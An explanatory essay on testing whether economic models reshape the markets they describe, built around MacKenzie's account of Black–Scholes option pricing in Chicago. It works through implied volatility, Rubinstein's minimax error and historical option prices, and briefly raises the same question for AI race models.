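# Convergence tests of performativity, from option prices to AI races

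## What a convergence test of performativity is

A model is performative when people's use of it changes the thing it describes. Weather models are not performative, because forecasts don't change the weather. Models of markets, firms and governments can be, because the people in them may read the model, build it into their tools or act on its results. This can push behaviour toward the model, so that a poor description becomes a good one. A convergence test checks whether that has happened.

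One way to find out is a convergence test, which measures the gap between a model's predictions and what people do, before and after they adopt the model, to see whether the gap has narrowed. The best-known evidence comes from Chicago, where option prices in the 1970s moved toward the values given by a formula that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973, then moved away from them after the stock market crash of October 1987. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) used the episode to work out what it would mean for a theory to make itself true. The same worry applies to race models, formal models in which rivals developing AI trade safety against the chance of finishing first. If a developer or a state cut back on safety because such a model predicts that its rivals will, the model would be helping to produce the race it describes.

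### Options and the Black–Scholes formula

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a set price. A call option is a right to buy, and a put option is a right to sell. The set price is called the strike price, and the date on which the right lapses is called the expiry.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and someone holds a call on it with a strike price of $100 and a year to run. If the share ends the year at $130, the holder buys it for $100 and gains $30, less the cost of the call. If it ends at $80, the holder lets the call lapse and loses only what the call cost. Since the holder's loss is limited but the gain is not, the call is worth more when the share price swings more. Volatility measures those swings, conventionally as the standard deviation of the share's returns, expressed per year.

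Economists had formulas for the price of a call option before 1973, but each contained something nobody could pin down. Case Sprenkle's 1961 formula needed a discount factor that depended on the stock's risk, which Sprenkle tried and failed to estimate from data. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, solved the problem with an argument about hedging. In their illustration, a share costs $15, a call on it costs $5, and for small moves the call gains or loses 50 cents for every dollar on the share. An investor who buys one share and sells two calls has put in $5 net, and small moves in the share cancel out. Large moves do not quite cancel, so if the share jumps by $5 in either direction before the investor can react, the $5 stake shrinks to $4.25. But if the investor continuously adjusts the number of calls as the share moves, the position has no risk.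 It must then earn the riskless rate of interest, because if it earned more, speculators would borrow money to build as many such positions as they could and drive the return back down.

That condition is enough to fix the price of the call:

$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + \left(r + \sigma^2/2\right)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here $C$ is the price of the call, $S$ the current share price, $K$ the strike price, $T$ the time to expiry in years, $r$ the riskless interest rate and $\sigma$ the volatility. $N(d)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $d$. The second term is roughly the present value of the strike price times the chance that the holder will pay it, calculated as if every asset earned the riskless rate. The first term is the value, calculated the same way, of the share that the holder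 would receive.

For the call above, with an interest rate of 5% and a volatility of 20%, the formula gives $10.45. With a volatility of 30%, it gives $14.23. The expected return on the share is not an input, which surprised even Black and Scholes. Two investors who disagree about whether the share will rise should still agree on the price of the call, provided they agree on how much the share will fluctuate.

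The derivation rests on what Black and Scholes called "ideal conditions" in the market:

- The short-term interest rate is known and constant.
- The share price follows a continuous random walk with constant volatility, so that prices at any later date have a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve).
- The share pays no dividends.
- The holder can exercise the option only at expiry.
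- Trading costs nothing.
- Investors can borrow any part of a security's price at the short-term rate.
- Investors can sell short, which means selling a share they do not own and settling up later, without penalty.

American markets in 1973 were nothing like this. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, calls the assumptions about trading "wildly unrealistic" for their time. Commissions were high, and the Federal Reserve's Regulation T barred investors from buying stock entirely on credit. Stock lenders held the proceeds of short sales as collateral and kept some or all of the interest. These details matter to a convergence test because a market's trading conditions can move toward the model's assumptions, just as its prices can move toward the formula.

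### Implied volatility

Four of the formula's inputs are easy to find. The share price is quoted, the strike price and expiry are in the contract, and the interest rate is more or less public knowledge. But the formula also needs the volatility of the share between now and expiry, which nobody can observe, so it gives no unique theoretical price to compare with the market's. If our call trades at $14.23 when someone expected $10.45, the difference doesn't show that the formula is wrong, because traders may just expect a more volatile year.

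The observer can run the formula backwards to find an option's implied volatility, which is the volatility that makes the formula return the option's market price. For the call at $14.23, the implied volatility is 30%.

Choosing the volatility that matches the market price makes the formula more or less unfalsifiable for a single option, but two options on the same share with the same expiry allow a test. The formula assumes that volatility is a property of the share and doesn't depend on the strike price, so every strike price must give the same implied volatility. Suppose a call with a strike price of $100 trades at $10.45, which implies a volatility of 20%, and a call with a strike price of $90 trades at $18.14. At 20%, the formula prices the second call at $16.70, and it needs a volatility of about 25% to reach $18.14. The share cannot have both volatilities over the same year, and no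 other single volatility will price both calls correctly. The size of the remaining error is a measure of the gap between the formula and the market. MacKenzie describes the equality of implied volatilities as the model's "key econometric test".

### What the use of a model can do

Seeing people use a model doesn't show that the use changed anything. MacKenzie uses nested categories to separate use alone from use that has an effect.

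Generic performativity, the widest kind, requires only that participants, regulators or others in the economy use the model. For example, economists' game theory was plainly present in the American auctions of radio spectrum. But on MacKenzie's reading, Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, two critics of the idea of performativity, in effect suggest that the process would have come out much the same without it. If they are right, the auctions are a case of generic performativity only.

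Effective performativity requires that using a model makes some difference. Burton Rissman, who was counsel to the Chicago Board Options Exchange, told MacKenzie that the Black–Scholes formula was what enabled the exchange to thrive, because it ended the complaint that options were a form of gambling. On that account, the formula had a large effect on the market, and would have had it even if option prices had never moved closer to what the formula predicted.

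Barnesian performativity occurs when using a model makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie named it after Barry Barnes, a sociologist who wrote about self-validating loops in social life (a metal disk is money if people collectively treat it as money). His example from outside the options market is the index fund. The Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory of share prices from the 1960s, implies that all investors hold the whole market as their mix of risky assets, which was widely known to be false. But related research suggested that professional stock-pickers could not systematically beat the market, which encouraged firms to launch funds that hold the shares in an index. As money went into those funds, more investors held roughly the same portfolio, and the prediction became "less untrue", as MacKenzie put it.

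Counterperformativity occurs when using a model makes the world less like the model. MacKenzie's possible example is portfolio insurance, an application of option theory meant to limit an investor's losses. It may have worsened the crash of 1987, after which option prices stopped fitting the theory, but he could not establish how much it contributed to the crash.

J. L. Austin used "performative" for utterances that do what they report, such as "I apologize." The philosopher Mäki argues that economics does not stand in this relation to the economy, and that stretching the word to cover both blurs a useful idea. He seems right about Austin's concept, since saying "I apologize" is itself the apology, whereas a printed formula doesn't move prices until somebody trades on it. His objection doesn't settle whether a model changes behaviour, but it does show that investigators can look for the tool,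 rule or routine through which the model reaches people's decisions.

### Why not "self-fulfilling prophecy"?

Sociology already had a term, "self-fulfilling prophecy", for a belief that comes true because people hold it. Robert K. Merton wrote about such prophecies in 1948, and his classic example was a bank run, in which fear that a bank will fail causes it to fail. MacKenzie gives three reasons for wanting another term.

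One reason is that he wants the name to show the strong cases as part of something broader, the building of economics into the infrastructure of markets. Another is that a prophecy depends on belief, which can change overnight, whereas a model built into software, a procedure or a printed table goes on having effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. This complicates a convergence test, because adoption, the point at which a model enters people's decisions, routines or tools, may not show in what they say they believe. Asking traders whether they trust the formula would therefore be the wrong way to date its adoption.

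His remaining reason is that Merton's term suggests a false or at least arbitrary belief, which comes true only because enough people share it. MacKenzie does not think that any formula could have become true in Chicago just by being used. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave half or double the price, and that everybody used it without noticing. In the example above, the halved formula would price the $10.45 call at about $5.20. A trader could buy it, sell about 0.64 of a share short against it, keep adjusting that hedge until expiry, and collect something close to the missing $5.20 with little risk. Those who sold at the formula's price would keep losing money until they stopped using it. With the doubled formula, the buyers would lose money instead. In MacKenzie's view, neither formula could have lasted.

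This argument is persuasive, and it rules out the silly version of performativity, in which economists can decree whatever prices they like. But it also means that a formula can take hold in a market only if trading for profit doesn't quickly push prices away from it, and the market might have drifted toward such a formula anyway. A model's influence is therefore harder to distinguish from ordinary learning when the model is more sensible.

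### The before-and-after comparison

MacKenzie's test, set out under the heading "Detecting Barnesian Performativity", compares price patterns and market conditions, such as typical trading costs and the ease of short selling, before and after a model's widespread adoption. If prices or conditions have moved toward the model, he writes, that is "evidence consistent with Barnesian performativity". Something other than the use of the model may have caused the change, and he treats the matter as a question of historical causation, which evidence can inform but not settle.

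The caveat matters in the Chicago case. Trading costs fell after 1973, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumption that trading costs nothing. MacKenzie lists technological change among the causes, and cheaper computing would have lowered costs even without the Black-Scholes formula. Ideally one would compare the same market with and without the formula, but that is impossible, and any two markets or periods that differ in their use of a model will usually differ in other ways too.

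A more troublesome rival explanation is that the formula was correct from the start. On this view, traders in a new and clumsy market priced options badly in 1973, and their prices moved toward the formula as they got better at it. MacKenzie concedes that if this were the whole story, "Barnesian performativity" would be "an empty gloss" on something that economists can describe in simpler terms. Both accounts predict a narrowing gap, so finding one cannot decide between them. He responds that prices moved away from the formula after 1987 and did not return. An earlier article, MacKenzie and Millo (2003), *Constructing a market, performing theory*, is much less guarded. It states flatly that option theory succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and because traders used it to exploit mispricing, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed. That may well be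 true, but a before-and-after comparison is not enough to support it.

Researchers cannot observe even the narrowing directly in the data, because a model's predictions about a particular market depend on further assumptions about that market. A gap may reflect a fault in those assumptions rather than in the model. This problem arose constantly in tests of the Capital Asset Pricing Model. Researchers usually had to assume that markets were efficient to test the model, and assume that the model was correct to test whether markets were efficient, so they could argue about which of the two an anomaly counted against.

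Theory can also affect the price records. Much early research on American shares relied on tapes of monthly returns from the University of Chicago. The compilers looked for typing errors with a rule that MacKenzie quotes. If a price moved by more than about 10% plus a dollar in one month and moved back by a similar amount in the next, they had reason to believe that the middle price was recorded wrongly. The rule was based on the finding that a share's change in one month is very nearly independent of its change in the next. It was a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it also made any genuine price that had jumped and come straight back look suspect.

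## Measuring the gap between option prices and the formula

Black and Scholes, who invented the formula, were also the first to compare it with market prices. *The Valuation of Option Contracts and a Test of Market Efficiency* (1972) used prices from the small, informal options market that existed in New York before the Chicago exchange opened. Most researchers could get only brokers' quotations, which weren't necessarily prices at which anyone traded. But Black and Scholes had the diaries of a broker who recorded every option contract written for his customers (to write an option is to sell a new one).

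To calculate a price from the formula, they had to supply their own estimate of each share's volatility. They found that buyers consistently paid more than the formula's value, while writers received roughly that value. The difference went on large transaction costs, which the buyers in effect paid. Buyers also overpaid by more for options on calm shares than for options on volatile ones, as if traders underestimated how much volatility should affect the price. Trading costs were too high for a speculator to profit from this pattern.

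Part of that pattern could have come from errors in the volatility estimates. Some of the shares that look most volatile have just had an eventful few months. Their estimated volatility is too high, so the formula overprices their options. The opposite happens with shares that look calm. These errors would make traders seem to underreact to volatility even if they judged it perfectly.

Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, tested early prices from the Chicago exchange in a study published in 1977. According to MacKenzie, Galai found that they differed from the formula by more than the New York prices had. This counts against the view that an organised exchange finds the right prices straight away, and it means that any later convergence began from a poor fit. But the market Galai studied was very young. According to Finnerty's *The Chicago Board Options Exchange and Market Efficiency* (1978),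 the exchange traded 34,599 contracts in May 1973, its first full month. Monthly volume reached 1.5 million during 1976. A market that grows more than fortyfold in three years might come to price options more consistently even without a formula.

### The minimax error

According to MacKenzie, the gap in Chicago had become too small to matter economically by the second half of the 1970s. The best evidence for this comes from a test that did not require volatility estimates. *Implied Binomial Trees* (Rubinstein, 1994) revisits Rubinstein's 1985 study, which used all reported trades and quotes for options on 30 shares between August 1976 and August 1978. The full record matters because an option's price has to be judged against the share price at the same moment. If an option last traded at noon and the share then rose by a dollar before the close, comparing the two closing prices would show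 a mispricing that nobody could have exploited.

Rubinstein checked whether implied volatilities were equal across strike prices. To put a size on the differences, he used the minimax error, which is the smallest pricing error the formula must make on a pair of options, whatever volatility is assumed. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose two options on the same asset with the same expiry but different strike prices.
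2. Assume a volatility, price both options with the formula, and compare each value with the option's market price. Record the larger of the two errors.
3. Repeat this for every volatility from zero to infinity.
4. Take the smallest of the recorded errors.

In symbols, if $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the market prices and $C_1(\sigma)$ and $C_2(\sigma)$ are the formula's values at volatility $\sigma$, the minimax error is

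$$E = \min_{\sigma}\ \max\big\{\,|C_1(\sigma) - P_1|,\ |C_2(\sigma) - P_2|\,\big\}$$

The measure needs no estimate of volatility because the procedure tries every possible value. If the minimax error is 50 cents, then whatever volatility is used, the formula misprices at least one of the two options by 50 cents or more.

The volatility that minimizes the larger error can be found without an unlimited search. The formula's value rises with volatility, so moving from one option's implied volatility to the other's increases the first option's error and reduces the second's. The larger error is smallest where the two are equal. Rubinstein rescaled this dollar error to an asset price of 100 so that a high share price wouldn't inflate it. He also calculated a percentage version by dividing each error by the option's market price and finding the volatility at which the two percentages match. He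 gave an error a minus sign if the option with the higher strike price had the lower implied volatility.

### A worked example

Suppose an index stands at 100, and two calls on it have 170 days to run. The call with a strike price of 91 has an implied volatility of 19%, and the call with a strike price of 109 has one of 12.5%. These are the rough figures that Rubinstein gives for 1992. If interest and dividends are zero, which keeps the arithmetic short, the market prices must be $10.68 and $0.73. No single volatility produces both:

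| Assumed volatility | Error on the 91 call | Error on the 109 call | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $1.13 | $0.00 | $1.13 |
| 14% | $0.91 | $0.27 | $0.91 |
| 15.74% | $0.61 | $0.61 | $0.61 |
| 17% | $0.39 | $0.88 | $0.88 |
| 19% | $0.00 | $1.32 | $1.32 |

At a volatility of 15.74%, the formula underprices the first call by 61 cents and overprices the second by the same amount. Any other volatility would make one of these errors larger, so the minimax dollar error is 61 cents.

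The percentage errors are equal at a volatility of about 12.9%, where the formula is wrong by 10% on both calls, or $1.07 on the first and 7 cents on the second. This volatility is close to the second call's implied volatility because a few cents are a large fraction of that call's 73-cent price.

Rubinstein's medians for such pairs in 1992 were 86 cents and 15.3%, so the example is right only to an order of magnitude. The implied volatilities would have to differ by about nine percentage points, rather than six and a half, to produce an error of 86 cents at this expiry. For 1986, Rubinstein's rough volatilities of 18.5% and 17% would produce an error of about 15 cents, which is above his median of about 4 cents.

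The quoted volatilities are probably loose descriptions of a typical pattern, and the medians deserve more weight. But Rubinstein calculated the medians from signed errors, so if the bias changes direction often within a year, the median can be close to zero even though the formula is noticeably wrong on most days.

### From thirty shares to the index

For the 30 shares in 1976–78, minimax percentage errors were around 2%. Rubinstein thought this made the formula "a good working guide", but that it was not accurate enough for professional options market-makers. The differences in implied volatility were statistically significant, so the formula was not exactly right. But the bias across strike prices changed direction between the earlier and later parts of the sample, so a rival formula that did better for a while would have done worse at other times.

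He later measured the errors again, this time for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each trading day from April 1986 to August 1992, he paired calls with between 125 and 215 days to expiry. In the widest pairs, one call had a strike price about 9% below the index (9% in the money) and the other had one about 9% above it (9% out of the money). Narrower pairs used strike prices about 3% either side. The table gives the yearly medians, all of which were negative in Rubinstein's convention:

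| Year | 9% in and 9% out: percentage error | 9% in and 9% out: dollar error per $100 of index | 3% in and 3% out: percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% | $0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1987 | 1.6% | $0.12 | 1.0% |
| 1988 | 7.0% | $0.55 | 3.5% |
| 1989 | 7.7% | $0.60 | 4.8% |
| 1990 | 11.2% | $0.91 | 5.9% |
| 1991 | 13.1% | $0.89 | 7.0% |
| 1992 | 15.3% | $0.86 | 8.8% |

The formula fit prices very well in 1986. With the index at about 225, the median error of 4 cents per $100 comes to about 10 cents on an actual contract price. By 1988 the percentage error on the same kind of pair was ten times as large. The fit also worsened for the narrow pairs, so the problem wasn't confined to options with extreme strike prices.

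Yearly medians cannot date the break precisely. The 1987 figure is already double the 1986 one, but it mixes more than nine months before the October crash with about ten weeks after it. It is also unclear whether the fit was still getting worse between 1990 and 1992. The percentage error on the wide pairs rose from 11.2% to 15.3%, but the dollar error fell slightly. The percentage error depends on the option's price, so it can rise when an out-of-the-money call gets cheaper, even if the formula misses the price by no more cents than before.

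### The break in the yardstick

No one used a single method to measure the formula's fit across the whole period. Taken together, the separate tests seem to show that the formula fit option prices poorly in New York, worse in early Chicago, well by the late 1970s, and better still in 1986, and then stopped fitting them.

The most serious problem is that Rubinstein's minimax errors start in August 1976, more than three years after the formula appeared in print and the Chicago exchange opened, so there is no minimax reading from before adoption. To get one, a researcher would need prices for pairs of New York options with the same expiry and different strike prices, but few reliable prices of any kind survive from that market.

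The 1972 test can't replace the missing reading because its errors combined a wrong relation between options with a wrong level of volatility. Such errors could shrink just because researchers got better at estimating volatility. The minimax error doesn't depend on whether the level is right. If every option on a share trades at an implied volatility of 40%, and the share's volatility then turns out to be about 20%, all the options were expensive but the minimax error is zero.

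It also leaves other implications of the formula untested. Rubinstein mentions two further checks, comparing options that differ only in expiry and comparing an option's implied volatility from one day to the next. He cites work by David Shimko, who found that between 1987 and 1989 the implied volatility of options on another index, the S&P 100, tended strongly to rise when the index fell, while the formula predicts no correlation.

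The assets also change between 1978 and 1986. Rubinstein chose S&P 500 options because he thought they came closest to the conditions the formula requires. Their holders could exercise them only at expiry, traders could hedge them easily with index futures (contracts to settle at a future value of the index), and an index is less likely to jump than most of the shares in it. The formula should fit these options better than options on single shares, regardless of what traders had learned in the meantime. The 2% for 1976–78 also covers a variety of pairs, whereas the 0.7% for 1986 is a signed median for one kind of pair. The fall from 2% to 0.7% is therefore poor evidence of further convergence.

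Only the period from 1986 to 1992 has data on the same market and the same kind of option, with the same measure used throughout. The formula's fit got much worse over that period. The evidence that prices moved away from the formula is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they had first moved toward it, yet the movement toward it is the main claim of the performativity account.

Other measures give different histories. In *The Information Contained in Option Prices and Market Efficiency*, Stubblebine repeated a trading test that Chiras and Manaster had run on Chicago options. The test checks whether hedged positions constructed with the formula earn more than they should. Stubblebine found about the same degree of inefficiency as the earlier study, so by that standard the market had not become more efficient between the two.

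The oldest prices are the hardest to reconcile with the convergence story. *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton* (Chambers and Saleuddin, 2019) examines options on metals that the economist John Maynard Keynes bought from London dealers between 1921 and 1931. The prices differed from the formula's values by 15% on average, a gap that Chambers and Saleuddin judge similar to that in modern markets. Studies of American share options in the 1870s and South African ones in the early twentieth century imply gaps two or three times as large.

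This 15% is unrelated to Rubinstein's 15.3% for 1992. Chambers applied the formula using each metal's actual volatility over the life of the option, which dealers could not have known in advance, so even a dealer who used the formula faithfully would have shown errors. Still, if the comparison with modern markets is sound, traders in at least one market priced options about as close to the formula half a century before it existed as traders do today, so by this measure the formula's use had little gap to close.

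### Whether the fit belongs to Black–Scholes

If prices in Chicago did move toward the formula's values, they may also have been moving toward those of other formulas, which give similar values.

Louis Bachelier, a French mathematician, worked out a way of pricing options in a thesis he submitted in 1900. He assumed that changes in an asset's price, measured in francs, follow a bell curve. Black and Scholes assumed that about percentage changes instead. With zero interest, Bachelier's approach gives a call the price

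$$C = (S-K)\,N(d) + s\sqrt{T}\,\varphi(d), \qquad d = \frac{S-K}{s\sqrt{T}}$$

where $s$ is the volatility in units of money per year and $\varphi(d)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $d$.

Schachermayer and Teichmann (2007), in *How Close Are the Option Pricing Formulas of Bachelier and Black-Merton-Scholes?*, compare the difference between the two formulas to that between simple and compound interest, which is tiny over a short period, as with most options, but enormous over a long one. For a call whose strike price equals the current price, they prove that Bachelier's value exceeds the Black–Scholes value by a fraction of at most $\sigma^2 T/12$. With 170 days to run and a volatility of 20%, the excess is at most 0.16%. On an index at 100, the Bachelier price is \$5.445 and the Black–Scholes price is \$5.441. For the far less volatile French bonds that Bachelier studied, the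 difference was around a hundred-millionth of the bond's price.

The Bachelier and Black–Scholes formulas give increasingly different prices as the strike price moves away from the current price. Bachelier's values correspond to higher Black–Scholes implied volatilities at low strike prices than at high ones. For the two calls in the worked example, if the index moves with a volatility of $17.75 a year, the implied volatilities are 18.6% at the lower strike and 17.0% at the higher one. These are very close to the approximate figures Rubinstein gave for 1986, the year Black–Scholes fitted best.

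The evidence doesn't show that the market was using Bachelier's formula. If prices had followed it exactly, the minimax errors on this pair would have been about 16 cents and 2.6%, but Rubinstein's medians for 1986 were only 4 cents and 0.7%. Those medians favour Black–Scholes. The 30 shares of 1976–78 are harder to judge because errors of around 2% are about as large as the difference between the two formulas, though Rubinstein's pairs had various strike prices and expiries. Bachelier's formula can't have fitted those shares throughout either, since its bias always runs in one direction and theirs reversed.

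The two formulas also rest on different arguments. Bachelier reasoned that a speculator's expected profit must be zero, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. He had no theory of hedging an option by continually trading the asset, which is central to the Black–Scholes derivation. So traders could have arrived at nearly the same prices for options near the money just by estimating an option's average payoff. MacKenzie reports that Bachelier found a reasonable fit between his predictions and the prices of his day.

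A harsher comparison uses a formula with hardly any theory in it. Figlewski (2002) made one in *Assessing the Incremental Value of Option Pricing Theory*, using more than 180,000 prices of S&P 500 options from 1991 to 1995. He warned that a model with little theory can score high on a popular measure of fit, the share of the variation in market prices that the model accounts for. Intrinsic value, which is what an option would pay if the asset's price stood still, accounted for 93% of the variation on its own. Black–Scholes, with volatility estimated from the previous 250 trading days, accounted for 98%, even though most academics and almost all traders think little of that version. Stephen Ross wrote in 1987 that option theory was the most successful theory in economics at explaining data, but part of any such success comes from intrinsic value, which can be calculated without a theory.

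Figlewski then set Black–Scholes against a curve with the right general shape for a call:

$$C = \sqrt{G + \frac{(S - Ke^{-rT})^2}{4}} + \frac{S - Ke^{-rT}}{2}$$

Here $S$ is the index minus the present value of upcoming dividends. The curve approaches zero when the option has almost no chance of paying off, approaches the intrinsic value when exercise is nearly certain, and bends smoothly in between. $G$ sets the general level of option prices and has no other meaning. Each day Figlewski fitted $G$ and the implied volatility to the previous day's prices and then checked how well each formula priced the options.

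Black–Scholes had a typical error of $1.398 when Figlewski used one volatility for all options of the same expiry, which is the only version consistent with the theory. (The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.) The curve, with one $G$ for each expiry, had a typical error of $1.280. Black–Scholes had the smaller error only when Figlewski allowed a different volatility for each strike price. The errors then fell to 51 cents for Black–Scholes and 54 cents for the curve.

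Traders use the formula with a different volatility for each strike price, which Figlewski describes as using the equation without the model. This version is nearly useless for a convergence test, because if each volatility comes from yesterday's market, the formula will fit today's prices as long as today's mispricing resembles yesterday's.

Black–Scholes did have a small advantage at hedging, so the theory seems to have added something there. Figlewski used each formula to decide how much of the index to hold against an option, usually for a day, and measured how far the value of the combined position moved. The typical error was 49.5 cents with Black–Scholes and 51.2 cents with the curve.

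All of Figlewski's prices come from after 1987, when a single volatility no longer worked across strike prices, which probably favors the curve. If every option traded at an implied volatility of 17.75%, Black–Scholes would be exactly right. With $G$ set to match the price of a call with a strike price of 100, the curve would overprice the example's 91 call by 66 cents and the 109 call by 33 cents. It would very likely have been less accurate than Black–Scholes in 1986. Comparing the two on Chicago prices from 1973 to 1978 would be more useful. If the errors of Black–Scholes shrank over those years while the errors of the curve did not, prices were moving toward Black–Scholes in particular. If both shrank, traders may only have been learning what a sensible set of option prices looks like.

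## How traders' use of the formula could have moved prices

If the formula helped to close the gap in Chicago, its use must have changed which options traders bought and sold, what it cost them to trade, or how many people were willing to sell options. MacKenzie argues that it changed all three, though these changes would have affected prices in different ways. Traders who compare options with the formula push the implied volatilities of options on the same share toward each other, which reduces the minimax error. Cheaper hedging and a more respectable market mostly bring in sellers, who lower the price of every option on the share, which may leave the minimax error unchanged.

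### Black's sheets and spreading

Fischer Black set up a service that sold printed sheets of theoretical option prices. With the sheets, traders didn't have to work out the formula's values by hand from mathematical tables, which was hardly fast enough for trading on a busy floor. Black's first service estimated each share's volatility from its past price movements, according to Chambers and Saleuddin.

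Market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell options throughout the day, used the sheets to find options on the same share that were expensive or cheap relative to each other. They sold the expensive option and bought the cheap one as a hedge, a practice called spreading.

Take the two mismatched calls on the $100 share from earlier, and suppose a sheet assumes a volatility of 20%. The $100 call trades at its printed value of $10.45, but the $90 call trades at $18.14 against a printed $16.70. Treating each call as an option on one share, a market maker could do the following:

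1. Sell 100 of the $90 calls for $1,814.
2. Buy 127 of the $100 calls for $1,327. By the formula, a $1 move in the share changes the $90 call by about 81 cents and the $100 call by about 64 cents, so 127 of one offset 100 of the other.
3. Adjust the numbers as the share moves, and close the position when the two prices come into line.

If the $90 call quickly falls to $16.70, the market maker gains $144. If the $100 call instead rises to $12.34, where its implied volatility matches the other call's 25%, the gain is about $240. The trade makes money either way, so the market maker doesn't need to know which volatility is right.

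The trade also shrinks the difference it exploits. If selling lowers the price of the $90 call by 40 cents and buying raises the price of the $100 call by 40 cents, the first call's implied volatility falls from 25% to about 23.6% and the second's rises from 20% to about 21.1%. The minimax error falls from about 83 cents to about 43 cents.

Without a model, a trader would see nothing wrong with the two starting prices. The call with the lower strike price should cost more, and the difference of $7.69 is too small for anyone to lock in a profit. A trader needs a formula, or something very like one, to see that the two prices imply different volatilities for the same share. This is the best reason to think the formula itself mattered here, and not just the presence of more traders.

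But spreading stops once the gap is too small to cover the cost of trading. The $144 has to cover 227 option trades at the start and another 227 at the end, so it disappears if each trade costs about 32 cents. When commissions fall, traders with the same sheets can close smaller gaps. The narrowing would then be due partly to the formula and partly to lower commissions, and prices alone wouldn't show how much each contributed.

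The evidence that spreading happened is fairly good. Black's 1975 document introducing his service survives among Rubinstein's papers, and option prices by the later 1970s matched the pattern spreading would have produced. The evidence on its scale is much weaker. MacKenzie's account establishes that market makers used the sheets, but not how many did or how much they traded. A stronger test would compare shares the sheets covered with shares they didn't, to see whether implied volatilities converged sooner for the covered shares.

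Some traders were doing something similar before Black and Scholes published. Edward Thorp, a mathematician, and his collaborator Sheen Kassouf held hedged positions in shares and warrants (long-dated call options that a company issues on its own shares). They used the same hedging ratio and regularly earned far more than the riskless rate. Their profits meant that there was mispricing and that traders could exploit it without the 1973 paper. The paper and the sheets made the method available to people who couldn't have devised it.

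### Regulation T and the cost of hedging

Someone who writes a call and hedges it with shares has to buy them, and Regulation T limited how much of the money they could borrow. For a call on 100 shares at the $100 strike price, the formula's hedge is about 64 shares, which cost $6,400. A market maker who must put up half of that needs $3,200 of their own money, ignoring the money received for the call. If the requirement drops to a quarter, they need $1,600, so the same capital can support twice as many hedges and they can afford to sell each option for less.

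Market makers got relief from the rule. MacKenzie, relying on research by his co-author Millo, reports that they could buy their hedges entirely with borrowed money as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the formula's hedging ratio. He calls this "a delightfully direct loop of performativity", because regulators used the model to grant an exemption that made one of its assumptions true. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon 2009) describes a smaller concession that cut market makers' required margin from 50% to 25%. The two accounts may refer to different rules or different dates.

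The condition about the hedging ratio is the most specific evidence for any of these effects. A regulator who had never heard of option theory might still have relaxed the rules for market makers, but would be very unlikely to have tied the relief to a number calculated with the formula.

It is much less clear whether the relief moved prices. Mixon followed options on one share, McDonald's, from 1971 to 1990, and measured how far their implied volatility exceeded the share's realized volatility (how much its price had actually varied over the previous 50 trading days). The excess shrank somewhat after the margin cut. But the share had just lost more than 40% of its value in a year, and it steadied at about the same time as the cut, so Mixon thinks the timing of the relief may have been a coincidence.

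MacKenzie also argues that use of the theory lowered trading costs. Large banks hold so many derivatives that most of the risks cancel out, and they can use the theory to identify what remains and hedge only that. In 1998, the trader Nassim Taleb wrote that such banks operated as if they had no transaction costs. This is a good example of a model's use making its own assumption more accurate, but it comes from a later and much larger market, so it does little to explain why prices in Chicago fitted the formula in 1976.

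### An answer to the charge of gambling

American option traders had long faced restrictions from lawmakers, exchanges and courts. In 1874, Illinois outlawed writing options on shares, gold or commodities. The New York Stock Exchange banned offers to trade options on its premises in 1885, and the traders moved into its smoking room. Courts treated contracts that the parties meant to settle in cash as bets and refused to enforce them. After the crash of 1929, the United States nearly banned options altogether.

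An options exchange needed an answer to the complaint that it was running a casino. Burton Rissman, the Chicago exchange's counsel, told MacKenzie that the formula had provided one by giving legitimacy to "hedging and efficient pricing". He thought the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, had very quickly come to see options as useful.

Rissman was in a good position to know what objections the exchange faced, so he is probably right that this one faded, but he is a weaker witness on why. He was speaking long afterward, he offered the link to the formula as his own judgement, and an exchange's lawyer might favour that explanation. The exchange also opened in the same year that the formula's main paper appeared, so the SEC can't have based its approval on long experience of traders using the formula. The SEC's own papers from before and after 1973 would be better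 evidence. *Constructing a market, performing theory* makes a broader claim, less dependent on one formula, that economics restored the respectability options had lost in the first half of the century.

Any respectability the formula gave options trading might have raised prices by attracting buyers, so to lower them it had to attract people willing to write options. MacKenzie suggests that the formula and its accompanying hedging methods gave people the confidence to write options at lower prices. Prices from before 1973 are relevant because they show what options cost when few people would write them and nobody had the formula.

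### Option prices before the formula

People traded options on shares long before there was any formula for pricing them. Murphy (2009), in *Trading options before Black‐Scholes*, used the ledgers of the broker Charles Blunt to study the London market of the early 1690s and found that its traders valued options by agreed criteria. The surviving prices are too patchy to test properly against the formula.

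The earliest usable prices come from New York. Kairys and Valerio (1997), in *The Market for Equity Options in the 1870s*, examined quotes that the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle* published each week from 1873 to 1875. They found that options were priced at roughly two to four times the formula's value. MacKenzie cites their work to explain that earlier booms in options trading died out because buyers could too rarely exercise at a profit.

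Mixon reexamined the same quotes, which were for one-month options on 17 shares, nearly all in railroads. Implied volatility averaged 49.7%, while the shares' realized volatility over the previous four weeks averaged 24.7%. One highly speculative share, the Boston, Hartford & Erie Railroad, had an implied volatility of 251% and inflates both averages. Without it, they are about 37% and 21%, so the options still implied nearly twice as much movement as the shares had shown.

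Sellers of these options charged a fixed $1 a share, plus commission, and haggled over the strike price, so an overpriced call had a strike price that was too high. For a $50 share with a volatility of 24.7%, the formula gives a one-month $1 call a strike price of about $51 (ignoring interest). At an implied volatility of 49.7%, the strike price is about $55.60, so the share has to rise by 11% within the month before the option is worth exercising.

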